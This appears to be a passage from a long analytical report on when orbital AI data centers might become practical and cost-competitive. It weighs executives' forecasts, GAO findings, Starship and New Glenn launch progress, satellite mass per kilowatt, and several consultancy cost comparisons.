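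Jeff Thornburg, who led the development of Starship's Raptor engine at SpaceX and now runs the spacecraft company Portal Space Systems, gave a rough schedule for space data centers in February 2026 (Goldman, 2026, *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space*). He expected "design iteration" on solar panels, cooling and other things until 2030, with mass production after that. He thought it would take at least three to five years to get something working properly. He also called the basic idea a "no-brainer" and warned against betting on Musk to fail.

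Testing takes time too. If the first AI1 flies in 2027 and is meant to last five years, nobody will have seen one complete its working life before 2032. SpaceX has the money to launch thousands before finding out whether they last, but a bank or a cautious customer might prefer to wait.

Meanwhile, companies will keep building data centers on the ground, and Goldman cites projections that they will spend more than $5 trillion on them by the end of the decade. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in an October podcast interview that a data center building lasts 30 years and that Amazon buys the servers only a few months before it needs them, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026). When the chips wear out, the owner can put new ones in the same building, with the same grid connection. To win that business, an orbital data center would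 have to cost less than putting new chips in an existing building, which is harder than competing with a new building. It would have a better chance of serving new demand, which requires new sites.

### Garman: launches are too rare and too expensive

Matt Garman of Amazon Web Services has given the most pessimistic date of the prominent doubters. In mid-November 2026 he said on the Source Podcast that orbital data centers were "highly unlikely" to be economically feasible or practical in the next decade or two. Giella reports that Garman's main reason was "relatively infrequent and expensive" rocket launches. His date refers roughly to cost parity.

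Counting from November 2026, Garman's decade or two ends between late 2036 and late 2046, a year later than the range Bezos gave in Turin, which runs from late 2035 to late 2045. But Bezos was predicting when orbital data centers will arrive, while Garman was giving a period in which they probably won't. If Garman meant ten years, both men could be right. If he meant twenty, he was contradicting Bezos, his own company's executive chairman, who had bet that it would take no longer than that.

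Garman had sounded more open to the idea in February, at the Cisco AI Summit in San Francisco, a day after Musk announced the merger of SpaceX and xAI. He said there that data centers in space would happen, but probably much later than people expected, according to Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman said space data centers likely to take longer*. He pointed out that server racks are heavy, that there were not enough rockets to launch a million satellites, and that signals to and from orbit would take time. "It is just not economical," he said, Bensinger reported for Reuters. He also said that humanity had never built a permanent structure in space. That is a weak point, because the International Space Station has been in orbit since 1998, and a fleet of satellites doesn't need to be permanent if its owner can replace them as they wear out.

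His other objections are mostly about today's rockets. In *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman pushes back* (Oreskovic, 2026), he accepts that launches will become cheaper. Business Chief's *Why AWS' CEO Says Space Data Centres Are Not a Near Prospect* reports that he also said Blue Origin might be useful if it got its costs "way down". His estimate of a decade or two therefore depends on a forecast about rockets, and he has not explained why launches should stay rare and expensive for that long. If Starship works as Musk hopes, Garman's main objection will mostly no longer apply.

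Amazon knows from experience how hard it can be to get launches. It is building a fleet of communications satellites, called Leo, to compete with Starlink, and by February it had asked the FCC for more time to launch 1,600 of them. On November 15 a Vulcan rocket failed about ten minutes into flight, destroying 40 Leo satellites. Gil (2026), in *ULA Vulcan Rocket Launch Fails, Losing 40 Amazon Leo Satellites*, calls it the first total mission failure in the 20-year history of United Launch Alliance, which makes the rocket.

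But Amazon is also planning for launches to become much more frequent. On December 3 Amazon (2026) announced that it had bought 120 launches on Blue Origin's New Glenn, starting in 2029, for more than 5,000 Leo satellites. If Blue Origin flew them over five years, it would launch two a month for one customer. Garman may still be right about the price.

His employer, Amazon, has invested heavily in data centers on Earth. It has more than 900 of them, and Jassy said it was spending $220 billion in 2026, though that includes much else besides data centers. Even so, he said, it had sold all its computing capacity for 2026, nearly all of it for 2027 and a large part for 2028. Amazon therefore has no wish to hear that its buildings will soon be out of date, and little reason to look for customers in orbit when it can't serve the ones it has.

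Amazon would also benefit in some ways if Garman turned out to be wrong. Cheaper rockets would help Leo, and Amazon Web Services could rent out computing in orbit if it became profitable. But Amazon would be foolish to put so much money into 30-year buildings if its managers expected data centers in orbit to undercut them by 2029. Garman's doubts are therefore probably sincere, though he could still be wrong about the rockets.

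Finding customers may be a bigger problem for orbital data centers than Garman has suggested. In the October interview, Jassy said that inference, the work of running a trained model, was still about ten times too expensive for most companies to build into their everyday software. If computing on the ground costs too much for them, they won't pay extra for it in orbit. The AI laboratories, which Jassy said consume enormous amounts of computing, are likelier customers.

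Garman did warn that the backlash against data centers on Earth threatened America's lead in AI, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon pledges $1B to data center communities*. In October Amazon promised more than $1 billion over five years for job training, community colleges and other programs in American communities that host its data centers. Musk cites similar opposition as a reason to build in space, while Amazon is betting that winning over local residents will cost less than going there.

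Google is testing chips in orbit, but it has doubters too. In early November Amanda Peterson Corio, its head of data center energy, said that putting a data center in orbit might cost up to 100 times more than building it on the ground, and that companies should explore "all the terrestrial options" first. The Information's *Google Energy Chief* called her remarks a reality check. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* noted that she spoke only weeks after Google's first launch for Project Suncatcher.

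A hundredfold difference seems far too high for the total cost, because the chips cost about the same wherever they run. In the earlier invented example of a $100 million data center on the ground, the satellites and launches would have to cost nearly $10 billion to carry $60 million of chips. Corio may have been thinking of energy alone, which is her field.

Her chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is more hopeful. In a December 2025 interview quoted by IBM, he said he had no doubt that people would see space as a more normal place to build data centers "a decade or so away". His date could be almost the same as Garman's, even though Pichai is funding an orbital program and Garman is not.

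### Son: capacity that comes late is worth little

Masayoshi Son, founder and chief executive of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, raised a different objection at a shareholder meeting of SoftBank's telecoms business on June 23, 2026. He said that the next few years would matter far more in the battle for AI than what might happen "a decade or so from now", and concluded, "He who strikes first wins" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Softbank CEO dismisses Elon Musk’s extraterrestrial data center idea*).

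Son did not give a precise forecast, but he evidently expects large-scale deployment to take about a decade. His argument would hold even if computing in orbit eventually became cheap. A company might have to choose between a gigawatt on the ground in 2028 and a cheaper one in orbit in 2036. If the AI race is over by 2032, the one in orbit would arrive too late to help the company win.

Son's argument works only if orbital data centers are that far off, so it can't be used as evidence against Musk's dates. If SpaceX had a large fleet by the end of 2028, as Musk predicts, that would fall within the years Son considers decisive. The argument also depends on the race having an end, after which extra computing loses most of its value, but Son doesn't seem to believe that himself. The day after his remarks, he set SoftBank a financial target 16 years away. He expects to reach it through artificial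 superintelligence, which would surely need a lot of computing in the 2030s.

Like Bezos, Son also said that electricity is a small part of a data center's cost compared with chips and other hardware. He thought the expense of launching the equipment and maintaining it in space would cancel out any savings on power. This is a fair reply to promises of lower electricity bills, but Musk's main complaint is that companies can't get enough electricity at any price. If the next few years decide everything, a company with idle chips has even more reason to pay for power wherever it can find it. Son's advice to build on the ground therefore depends on power being available there in time.

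Son also raised communication delays, though a few extra milliseconds would hardly matter to a chatbot's users. Josep Miquel Jornet, who teaches electrical and computer engineering at Northeastern University, made the point more carefully, telling Goldman that fiber would always be faster and more efficient than sending every prompt to orbit. That disadvantage would not stop people from using the service.

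SoftBank is one of the main backers of Stargate, an OpenAI-led project to build AI data centers across the United States. The plan is to spend $500 billion over four years, and SoftBank initially committed $19 billion. Son therefore gains if investors believe building on the ground now is the way to win. He and Musk are also old rivals. When Son and his partners announced Stargate in January 2025, Musk wrote that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion.

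### Curlee, Howard and the GAO paper

Doubters with no obvious financial interest in the question also think Musk's dates are too early. Kathleen Curlee studies the American space economy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. She told Goldman in February that data centers in space were not technologically feasible at the moment. She said of the dates 2030 and 2035, "I really don't think that's possible." She seems to have meant large-scale deployment, since the question was whether data centers in orbit could replace the huge AI facilities on the ground.

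Curlee didn't say which date she would believe. One difficulty she named was that satellites in crowded orbits would have to avoid collisions without waiting for instructions from the ground. Starlink satellites already do this, though nobody has tried it with a fleet of a million.

Goldman writes that many experts think meaningful scale is "decades away", but none of the people she quotes says so. Curlee rules out 2035, and Thornburg expects mass production some time after 2030. Jornet calls two to three years unrealistic "at the scale being promised" and thinks that by then there might be three to five satellites that together resemble a tiny data center. That would fit with SpaceX flying its first few AI1s in 2027 or 2028, but not with Musk's figure of thousands.

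One of the article's figures understates the area of solar panels needed in space. Boon Ooi, who studies semiconductors at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, said that a gigawatt would take roughly one square kilometer of panels. Only about 1.36 gigawatts of sunlight falls on a square kilometer in space, so the panels would have to convert nearly three quarters of it into electricity. At the 250 watts per square meter that SpaceX assumes, a gigawatt takes four square kilometers.

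Karen Howard of GAO is less pessimistic than Curlee. She expects space data centers big enough to replace large ones on the ground to arrive in the mid-2030s, eight to ten years away and near the early end of Bezos's range. She told Giella that they would first have to overcome "significant engineering hurdles", including power, cooling and data transfer. Giella adds that this would take heavy federal investment in infrastructure and suppliers. But SpaceX itself is paying for most of what it needs, so it may not have to wait for Congress. Howard's agency advises legislators and sells nothing, so her estimate is probably the least biased of the group, though she hasn't published her reasoning.

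She is also the contact for GAO's short April 2026 paper on the subject. The paper contains no cost estimate, but it explains why the engineering problems are hard to solve separately. Bigger solar panels give a satellite more power, and a bigger radiator lets it run hotter chips for longer, but both add weight and launch costs. GAO thinks cheaper data centers in space may depend on solving power, cooling and communications without adding much size or weight.

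GAO points out that large data centers would need solar arrays bigger than any launched and assembled in space by April 2026. A gigawatt data center built as a single structure would need about 1,600 times the panel area of the International Space Station, which has roughly 2,500 square meters. AI1 needs only 600 square meters. SpaceX avoids the giant array by spreading the work over thousands of satellites, but those satellites then have to exchange data, and GAO says better data transfer may also need to be developed, especially for training AI.

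GAO also notes that radiation in orbit can corrupt data and wear out hardware, and that protecting the chips may cost money or slow them down. Other satellites could in principle make repairs, but GAO considers that technology underdeveloped. Operators might therefore retire computing satellites sooner than other kinds, which would mean more launches to replace them and possibly more debris. GAO also asks whether the United States has enough launch sites for a big increase in satellites. A shortage could delay a company even after it had solved its engineering problems.

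### Can money shorten the wait?

Ariel Ekblaw thinks the doubters underestimate what money can do. She is co-founder and chief executive of the Aurelia Institute, which researches and designs structures for living and working in space. She told Giella that data centers in orbit were "not a slam dunk", and listed cooling, radiation and the difficulty of upgrading chips as problems. But she called them "not insurmountable", and expected companies to overcome them because people like Musk and Bezos were promising so much capital. Her institute wants to see large-scale industry in space, so she has her own reasons to be hopeful. The Innovation for Cool Earth Forum also expects the technology within a few years.

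Her argument is strongest for engineering. A company with enough money can build several radiators, fly them all and keep the one that works. SpaceX has shown how quickly this approach can work, going from 25 orbital flights in 2020 to 165 in 2025. But Amazon set aside $10 billion for Leo and still fell behind, partly because it couldn't buy enough rides on other companies' rockets.

Cost parity is harder to achieve by spending more. Large orders lower prices, but they also lower them on the ground, where companies are spending far more. In the second quarter of 2026 SpaceX had $2.6 billion for Starship, satellites and everything else outside AI computing, while Amazon was spending an average of about $55 billion a quarter. Musk and Bezos have promised much larger sums for space, but most of that money has yet to go into computing satellites. Ekblaw did not say when the money would produce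 a large data center in orbit.

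## Whether rockets can carry enough, cheaply enough

Bezos says that launches must become ten times cheaper, and Garman complains that they are both too expensive and too rare. The launch price matters most for cost parity, while the number of launches limits how large a fleet can get and how soon. If a cheap rocket flew only ten times a year, a small orbital data center might make money, but nobody could put a hundred gigawatts in orbit. A rich company could build a huge fleet with an expensive rocket that flew several times a day, but at a loss.

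### What a kilogram costs today

SpaceX lists a launch on its Falcon 9 rocket at $74 million through 2026, according to the trade website New Space Economy. The rocket can lift up to 22,000 kilograms to low Earth orbit, which works out to about $3,400 per kilogram. But it can lift that much only if SpaceX discards the booster, the large first stage, instead of landing it for reuse. When SpaceX recovers the booster, the rocket carries less, so each kilogram costs more. Some sources still cite about $2,700 per kilogram, a figure from before SpaceX raised its prices.

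The price per kilogram also depends on how full the rocket is. Contrary Research points out that a customer who buys a whole launch pays the full price even if the satellite uses only part of the rocket's capacity. Owners of small satellites can share a rocket, but in early 2026 SpaceX charged them $350,000 for up to 50 kilograms to a sun-synchronous orbit, or at least $7,000 per kilogram. A company launching thousands of computing satellites could fill every rocket and pay close to the lowest price per kilogram.

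Falcon Heavy, a larger rocket derived from Falcon 9, is cheaper per kilogram when full. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), Google's paper introducing Project Suncatcher, puts its price at about $1,800 per kilogram. Bezos did not say which price his factor of ten starts from. A tenfold fall would bring Falcon 9's list price to about $340 per kilogram and Falcon Heavy's to about $180.

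These are prices for customers. When SpaceX launches its own satellites, it pays only its own costs, which it doesn't publish. The Google paper cites estimates that SpaceX keeps up to 75 percent of the price as margin, so a kilogram on Falcon 9 might cost the company as little as $850. Musk could therefore reach cost parity for Starmind while launches were still too expensive for Google. Blue Origin would have the same advantage with Project Sunrise if its rocket were flying.

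### What Starship costs

One customer's price for Starship is public. The space company Voyager Technologies is to pay $90 million for a launch, according to its annual report, which Okafor (2026) cites in *Voyager's 10-K Accidentally Disclosed the Most Important Number in Space Economics*. Okafor divides this by 150 tons to get $600 per kilogram. With the 100 tons that SpaceX gives as Starship's design payload when it reuses both stages, the price is $900 per kilogram, roughly a quarter of Falcon 9's. That is a big reduction, but well short of the tenfold fall Bezos wants. At $340 per kilogram, SpaceX would have to charge $34 million for a 100-ton launch.

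Musk is aiming for much lower launch costs. SpaceX's public target is $100 per kilogram, according to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*. With a 100-ton payload, that is $10 million a launch, which R&D World reports as Musk's standing target. He has also suggested $1 million to $2 million if Starship flies extremely often. The same article says recent test flights cost around $100 million each.

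Reuse would have to account for nearly all of the difference between $100 million and $10 million. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimated that launching on Starship 4, a planned larger version, would cost SpaceX about $460 per kilogram if each rocket flew once, $60 or less if every part flew ten times, and $15 or less if every part flew a hundred times. Fuel alone would cost about $8 per kilogram. With ten flights per part, customers would pay less than $250 per kilogram even if SpaceX kept a 75 percent margin.

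That calculation assumes that refurbishing a rocket between flights costs about 1 percent of what the rocket cost to build, as on Falcon 9. At 15 percent, the hundred-flight figure rises from $15 to $38, which is still very cheap. But Falcon 9 is a doubtful guide, because SpaceX has flown a single booster up to 34 times but never reuses the rocket's upper stage. Starship's upper stage comes back from orbit, much faster and hotter than any booster. The Space Shuttle also came back from orbit and flew again, but workers spent months getting it ready between flights, and Okafor puts its price at $54,545 per kilogram.

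### Both rockets in December 2026

SpaceX designed both of Starship's stages to return to the launch site, where mechanical arms on the launch tower catch them. Starship had flown 11 tests by the time SpaceX filed its S-1 in May, according to Tunguz, and it flew four more by the middle of November. None of the first 13 flights went into orbit.

Starship first reached orbit on its 14th flight, on September 28. Boyle (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, reported that one of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early. SpaceX cut the mission to nearly two orbits, but Starship still delivered 26 working new V3 Starlink satellites. Fortune reported in May that the S-1 scheduled the first payloads in orbit for the second half of 2026, so SpaceX met that schedule.

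On November 13 SpaceX launched Starship again, with another 26 satellites, and tried for the first time to catch both stages on one flight. The booster ended up in the Gulf of Mexico, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). The upper stage stayed in orbit for most of a day, and on November 14 the tower caught it, which Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) calls a first. Smith's *Starship IFT-15 is in Orbit* (2026) notes that SpaceX had caught three boosters on earlier flights but had not attempted another catch since the eighth flight. SpaceX has now recovered each stage, but never both from the same launch, and it has yet to send the same upper stage to orbit twice.

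Starship has also not carried close to 100 tons. According to a Reuters story in The News, its payload bay can hold up to 60 V3 satellites. If 60 of them weigh no more than 100 tons, then the 26 on each orbital flight weighed at most about 43 tons. At $100 million a flight, that is at least $2,300 per kilogram, not much cheaper than buying a Falcon 9 launch. These were test flights, so the figure is a poor guide to the price in 2029, but SpaceX would have to cut it by more than 95% to reach $100.

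New Glenn is in worse shape. The explosion on May 28 destroyed the rocket and damaged the only pad it could use, according to Tech Times' *Blue Origin Targets New Glenn Return in 2026* (2026). Blue Origin had planned to launch 48 Amazon Leo satellites a few days later. In early November its chief executive, Dave Limp, told employees in a memo that the next flight would slip from the end of 2026 to January 2027, because bad summer weather and other problems had slowed repairs to the pad. A person familiar with the schedule told CNBC that the delay was only about ten days, according to 凤凰网's *蓝色起源新格伦火箭因发射台重建延误复飞推迟至2027年1月* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's report. Galluccio's *New Glenn, ritorno al volo non prima del 22 gennaio 2027* (2026) reported that by the end of the month the date was January 22 at the earliest.

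Rebuilding a wrecked pad in under eight months would be quick. Blue Origin announced in October that it would expand its Florida launch site, aiming for several flights a week by the end of the decade. But for now Bezos has no large rocket in service, and no rival is forcing SpaceX to lower its prices.

### How much satellite each kilowatt needs

The cost of launching a computer into orbit depends on both the price per kilogram and how many kilograms the computer needs. In his plan for a terawatt a year, Musk assumes 100 watts of computing per kilogram of satellite, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt.

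At $1,500 per kilogram, a round figure somewhat below Falcon Heavy's price, launching the 10 kilograms needed for each kilowatt would cost $15,000, or $15 billion for a gigawatt. A tenfold fall in launch prices would cut that to $1,500 per kilowatt, or $1.5 billion for a gigawatt. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) makes the same calculation at $200 per kilogram and gets $2 billion for a gigawatt, which it calls modest beside the cost of building an AI data center on Earth.

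Launch cost rises in proportion to a satellite's mass. SpaceX has given figures of 70 and 75 kilowatts per ton for AI1, or 13 to 14 kilograms per kilowatt, about 40 percent more than Musk's ratio. If those figures use the satellite's peak power of 150 kilowatts, its average of 120 kilowatts gives about 18 kilograms per kilowatt. *Starmind ya tiene chip de NVIDIA y fecha de lanzamiento* (2026), from the Latin American telecoms publication TeleSemana, criticizes SpaceX for not publishing a breakdown of the satellite's mass or explaining what its ratio includes. It adds that the satellite would need two to four times as much mass according to independent models, including one by Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. That would be roughly 27 to 53 kilograms per kilowatt.

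Satellites already in orbit provide another check. The Google paper lists the mass and solar power of four communications satellites, though the power figures for the two Starlinks are its own estimates. The table below gives each satellite's mass per kilowatt and what launching a kilowatt would cost before and after a tenfold fall in launch prices.

| Satellite | Kilograms per kilowatt | Launch cost per kilowatt at $1,500/kg | At $150/kg |
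|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's ratio | 10 | $15,000 | $1,500 |
| AI1, at 70 kW per ton | 14 | $21,000 | $2,100 |
| Starlink v2 mini | 21 | $31,000 | $3,100 |
| Starlink v1 | 37 | $56,000 | $5,600 |
| OneWeb | 188 | $281,000 | $28,100 |
| Iridium | 430 | $645,000 | $64,500 |

OneWeb and Iridium satellites needed little power, so their builders had no reason to keep this ratio low. The Starlinks are a fairer comparison, and they have been improving. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* puts the solar power of each V3 satellite at about 100 kilowatts. If each weighs no more than about 1.7 tons, as the size of Starship's payload bay suggests, the ratio is at most about 17 kilograms per kilowatt.

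AI1's 14 kilograms per kilowatt would be a believable next step if the satellite only had to generate power, but it also has to carry a rack of AI chips and a radiator of about 110 square meters. Leaving out Starlink's large antennas saves some weight, but without SpaceX's weight breakdown it is hard to judge whether that makes up for the chips and the radiator. Musk's figure of 10 seems more like a goal for a later design.

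### Counting the launches

At Musk's ratio, a gigawatt weighs 10,000 tons, or 100 Starship launches carrying 100 tons each. A hundred gigawatts a year, the rate he hopes for by the end of 2029, would take 10,000 launches a year, a little more than one an hour. Patel put this to him in February, and Musk agreed, adding that airlines fly far more often. At AI1's stated weight, the same 100 gigawatts would take about 14,000 launches. A terawatt a year would take at least 100,000 launches, or about one every five minutes.

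The figures in SpaceX's S-1 filing also work out to 10 kilograms per kilowatt. The S-1 gives about one million tons a year for 100 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 3,000 tons the whole world now launches, according to Eka (2026), in *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*. SpaceX also says in the filing that the goal "will require thousands of launches per year". Morningstar, the investment research firm, estimated 6,667 flights a year, which matches a million tons at 150 tons per Starship. At 200 tons per Starship, it would take 5,000 flights.

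Regulators have allowed much less than that. Canales (2026), in *Starmind: licensed, not proven*, added up the Starship launches approved or cleared at three sites and got about 145 a year. At 100 tons each, they could carry 14,500 tons a year, enough for about 1.5 gigawatts at Musk's ratio or 1 gigawatt at AI1's. At the loads Starship has carried so far, they could carry enough for about half a gigawatt.

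Canales concludes that launch capacity, cooling and chip life support "a pilot fleet at most". He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that asked the FCC to reject Starmind, but his launch count is easy to check and SpaceX's own numbers support it. That count rules out a million satellites for a long time. If each AI1 weighs 2.1 tons, 145 full launches a year could carry about 6,800 of them. Since each is meant to last five years, the fleet would stop growing at around 34,000, because every launch would then be needed to replace worn-out satellites.

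But 34,000 satellites would supply about 5 gigawatts, far more than a pilot would. On launches alone, Canales's conclusion is therefore too strong. The approvals could also change. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American launches, held public meetings on November 17 about allowing more Starship flights from Texas. For now, SpaceX is approved for far more flights than it can make. It flew four Starships between May and November.

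The main uncertainty is how quickly Starship's launch rate can grow. At AI1's weight, Musk's June targets would require Starship to be flying about 140 times a year by the end of 2027 and 1,400 times a year by the end of 2028. SpaceX took five years to build up to its 165 flights in 2025, with a rocket that was already reliable. Going from a launch every couple of months to four a day in two years would be unprecedented. Starship will also have to take over more Starlink launches as SpaceX winds down Falcon 9.

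Musk's July forecast of a large-scale deployment by 2028 would require much less. Three hundred megawatts of AI1s would weigh about 4,300 tons, which Starship could carry in 43 launches of 100 tons each, or about 100 launches if it still carried only 43 tons. SpaceX could plausibly fit that into two years if it starts reusing both stages in 2027. If upper stages need long repairs after each flight, SpaceX would have to build a new one for nearly every launch, and 2028 would be very hard to meet.

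### Google's forecast for the mid-2030s

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked how cheap launches would have to be for an orbital data center to compete on energy costs. They divided the cost of launching a satellite by its power and by the number of years it would last. They then compared the result, a yearly launch cost per kilowatt, with the yearly electricity bill of a data center on Earth.

Launching a Starlink v2 mini that lasts five years costs $14,700 per kilowatt per year at $3,600 per kilogram, the assumed price for Falcon 9. American data centers pay between $570 and $3,000 per kilowatt per year for electricity. At $200 per kilogram, the launch cost drops to $810, within that range. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, so it shows when launch cost stops being the obstacle, not when orbit becomes cheaper overall.

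A lighter satellite could reach the same cost at a higher launch price. At AI1's stated weight and Voyager's $900 per kilogram, launch would cost about $2,600 per kilowatt per year, comparable with the most expensive American electricity. If the independent models are right about AI1's weight, the cost would be between $5,000 and $10,000. AI1's weight therefore matters about as much as Starship's price, but SpaceX has published much less about the weight.

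The paper projects that launch prices will fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035. It assumes a learning curve, in which a product's price falls by a steady percentage each time the total ever produced doubles. From Falcon 1, SpaceX's first rocket, to Falcon Heavy, the lowest price per kilogram fell by about 20 percent each time the total mass SpaceX had launched doubled. The forecast starts from Falcon Heavy's price of $1,800 per kilogram and a total of about 400 tons launched. Reaching $200 would take nearly ten more doublings, to a total of about 370,000 tons.

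SpaceX's later record offers evidence both for and against the curve. The company has launched about 7,400 tons since 2023, which by the curve should have brought the price down to around $700 by now. Instead, it has raised the list price of Falcon 9. But the curve follows the lowest price each new rocket offers, and Voyager's $600 to $900 for Starship fits it well. SpaceX has not yet delivered that launch, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues warn that their result depends heavily on the starting point.

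The forecast also assumes about 1,800 Starship launches over ten years, or 180 a year, with 200 tons on each. If Starship carries only 100 tons, the same tonnage would take about 370 launches a year. In the paper's slower case, SpaceX launches 104,000 tons and the price reaches $300 by the mid-2030s. At 100 tons a flight, that takes roughly 100 launches a year, fewer than regulators have approved. So $300 looks like the safer forecast for that date, and it would still satisfy Bezos if he was measuring from Falcon 9's list price.

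A date of 2035 is close to the start of the range Bezos gave in Turin and about six years after Musk's date for cost parity. For Musk to be right, launch costs would have to fall faster than the learning curve predicts. In the paper's other calculation, SpaceX's costs could fall below $60 per kilogram if Starship's parts each fly ten times, even before the company has launched hundreds of thousands of tons. That could happen before 2030, but it depends on reusing an upper stage that SpaceX has caught only once.

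The learning curve also depends on somebody buying all those launches. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the mass launched is unlikely to keep growing fast enough unless companies other than SpaceX build large constellations, and they suggest that computing in space could supply the demand. Orbital data centers would then need cheap launches that depend on orbital data centers being built. SpaceX can get around this by filling Starships with its own computing satellites before they make money, much as it filled Falcon 9s with Starlinks.

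## Whether computing in orbit can cost less than on the ground

Computing in orbit is at least as cheap as on the ground if, for each kilowatt of computing, the launch, the satellite and any losses from early failures cost no more than the electricity, building and cooling saved on the ground. The price of the chips doesn't affect the comparison unless they fail or go out of service sooner in orbit, because the operator then has to buy more.

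Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, puts the condition roughly like this:

(L + B) × m + C ≤ G

L is the price of launching a kilogram, B is the cost of building a kilogram of satellite, and m is the satellite's mass per kilowatt. C is the cost of data links and operations. G is the cost of the building, power equipment and cooling for one kilowatt on Earth, which Turyshev puts at $10,000 to $40,000 without the chips. He expects a satellite to weigh about 40 kilograms per kilowatt, so launching and building each kilogram could together cost at most $250 to $1,000. Falcon 9's list price for launch alone is several times higher than that. At the 14 kilograms per kilowatt that SpaceX states for AI1, the limit would be about $700 to $2,900.

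Turyshev's limit leaves out the ground data center's electricity bill, which biases the comparison against orbit. But it also compares a satellite that lasts about five years with a building that lasts 15 or more. The operator would have to replace the satellite at least twice during the building's life, so the limit is probably too favorable to orbit overall.

Electricity is the easiest saving to estimate. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a kilowatt used continuously costs about $530 a year, or $2,600 over five years. Launching a kilowatt of AI1 at $1,500 per kilogram costs about $21,000, eight times the five-year electricity cost. If launches became ten times cheaper, as Bezos wants, the cost would drop to $2,100, slightly less than the electricity saved. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the launch price would have to fall to $65 per kilogram for the electricity saved to cover it.

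*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* estimates that energy for a gigawatt of computing costs $0.6 billion a year on the ground. Saving that money would cover the paper's $2 billion launch bill in less than four years. But the paper gives no price for the satellites, which could easily cost more than the launch.

### Would cheaper chips help?

Bezos's first condition was that energy become a larger share of the cost, which he expects to happen as chips get cheaper. But in the earlier example of a hypothetical $100 million data center, halving the $60 million spent on chips did not change the $15 million saved on energy. The example's cost split is realistic, since the research group Epoch AI puts servers at 60 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center.

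Cheaper chips would make orbit look slightly worse in percentage terms. Suppose a data center costs $100 million on the ground, including $60 million for chips, and that moving it to orbit adds $40 million for satellites and launches but saves $35 million in ground costs. Orbit then costs $105 million, or 5 percent more. With chips at half price, it costs $75 million against $70 million on the ground, or 7 percent more. A company might spend the savings on extra chips, which would raise its electricity bill on the ground but require extra satellites in orbit.

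Energy's share could also rise because electricity became more expensive, which would make orbit more competitive. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, each kilowatt in orbit would save about $5,300 over five years instead of $2,600. Cheaper satellites and launches would also help.

Cheaper chips do help in a way Bezos didn't mention, by making spares less expensive. If nobody can repair a satellite, the operator has to send up spare chips or accept that it will lose computing power. If it needs a fifth more chips than it would on the ground, the extra chips in the example cost $12 million at today's price and $6 million at half price. Bezos's first condition therefore matters somewhat, but because chips break rather than because of energy's share of the total cost.

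### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how much more orbit would cost today range from about one and a half times the cost on the ground to more than four times. The most detailed comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), in *To Boldly Go*, priced a small cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 chips that draws 30.5 kilowatts. They calculated what it costs to own and run one chip for an hour:

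| Cost per chip per hour | Orbit | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $2.00 | $1.81 |
| Satellite and launch, or building, power equipment and cooling | $6.29 | $0.36 |
| Running costs, including electricity | $0.36 | $0.21 |
| Total | $8.64 | $2.37 |

Computing in orbit costs 3.6 times as much as on the ground. The chips and servers cost about $980,000 to buy in either place. Nishball and colleagues estimate a higher hourly cost for them in orbit because they assume that financing a risky space venture costs 15 percent a year, compared with 10.3 percent on the ground.

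Most of the difference comes from the second row. The satellite and its launch cost $3.1 million, eight times as much as the building and equipment on the ground, and the satellite lasts five years instead of 15. Running costs aren't lower in orbit yet, because the whole expense of ground control is spread over a small fleet. Nishball and colleagues then allow for spare chips and for interruptions caused by radiation, which raises the figures to $10.91 in orbit and $2.49 on the ground, a ratio of 4.4.

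Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space startup Varda, built an online calculator that gives a lower ratio. According to *Crunching the numbers*, it estimates that building a gigawatt on the ground and running it for five years would cost $15.9 billion. 3DTested gives his baseline for orbit as $51.1 billion, or 3.2 times as much. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation gives $42.4 billion, so the baseline seems to have changed. Users can adjust 15 inputs, and the launch price and the satellite's cost per watt greatly affect the result.

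McCalip's $15.9 billion almost certainly doesn't include the chips. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, puts the computing hardware alone at $25.6 billion for a gigawatt. Adding that sum to both sides of McCalip's comparison makes orbit about 1.8 times as expensive as the ground instead of 3.2 times, though the difference in dollars stays the same.

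The consultancy Bain & Company gives the lowest estimate of today's cost in orbit relative to the ground. It estimates that 100 megawatts in orbit would cost about 50 percent more per kilowatt. Bain assumes that chips cost the same in both places and last five years. It also assumes that launching on a Falcon 9 costs about $600 per kilogram, which is less than a fifth of the list price and below the low estimate of what SpaceX pays. Launch is the largest cost in Bain's comparison, so a more realistic launch price would raise the ratio substantially.

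BCG, another consultancy, compared costs over 20 years. It estimated $660 million to $750 million per megawatt in orbit and $230 million to $300 million on the ground, which makes orbit 2.5 to 3 times as expensive. It assumed a launch price of about $1,500 per kilogram, and its totals imply a mass of about 20 kilograms per kilowatt.

In BCG's model, the chips alone cost more in orbit than a whole data center costs on the ground. They cost at least $330 million per megawatt, about half of the orbital total. The most likely reason is that BCG expects many satellites to fail, and a failure can make a satellite's working chips unusable. If launches cost two-thirds less and satellites weighed half as much, the ratio of orbital to ground costs would fall to 1.8 with the failure rate still at 30 percent, and to 1.5 if that rate fell to 10 percent.

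### Starcloud's twentyfold saving

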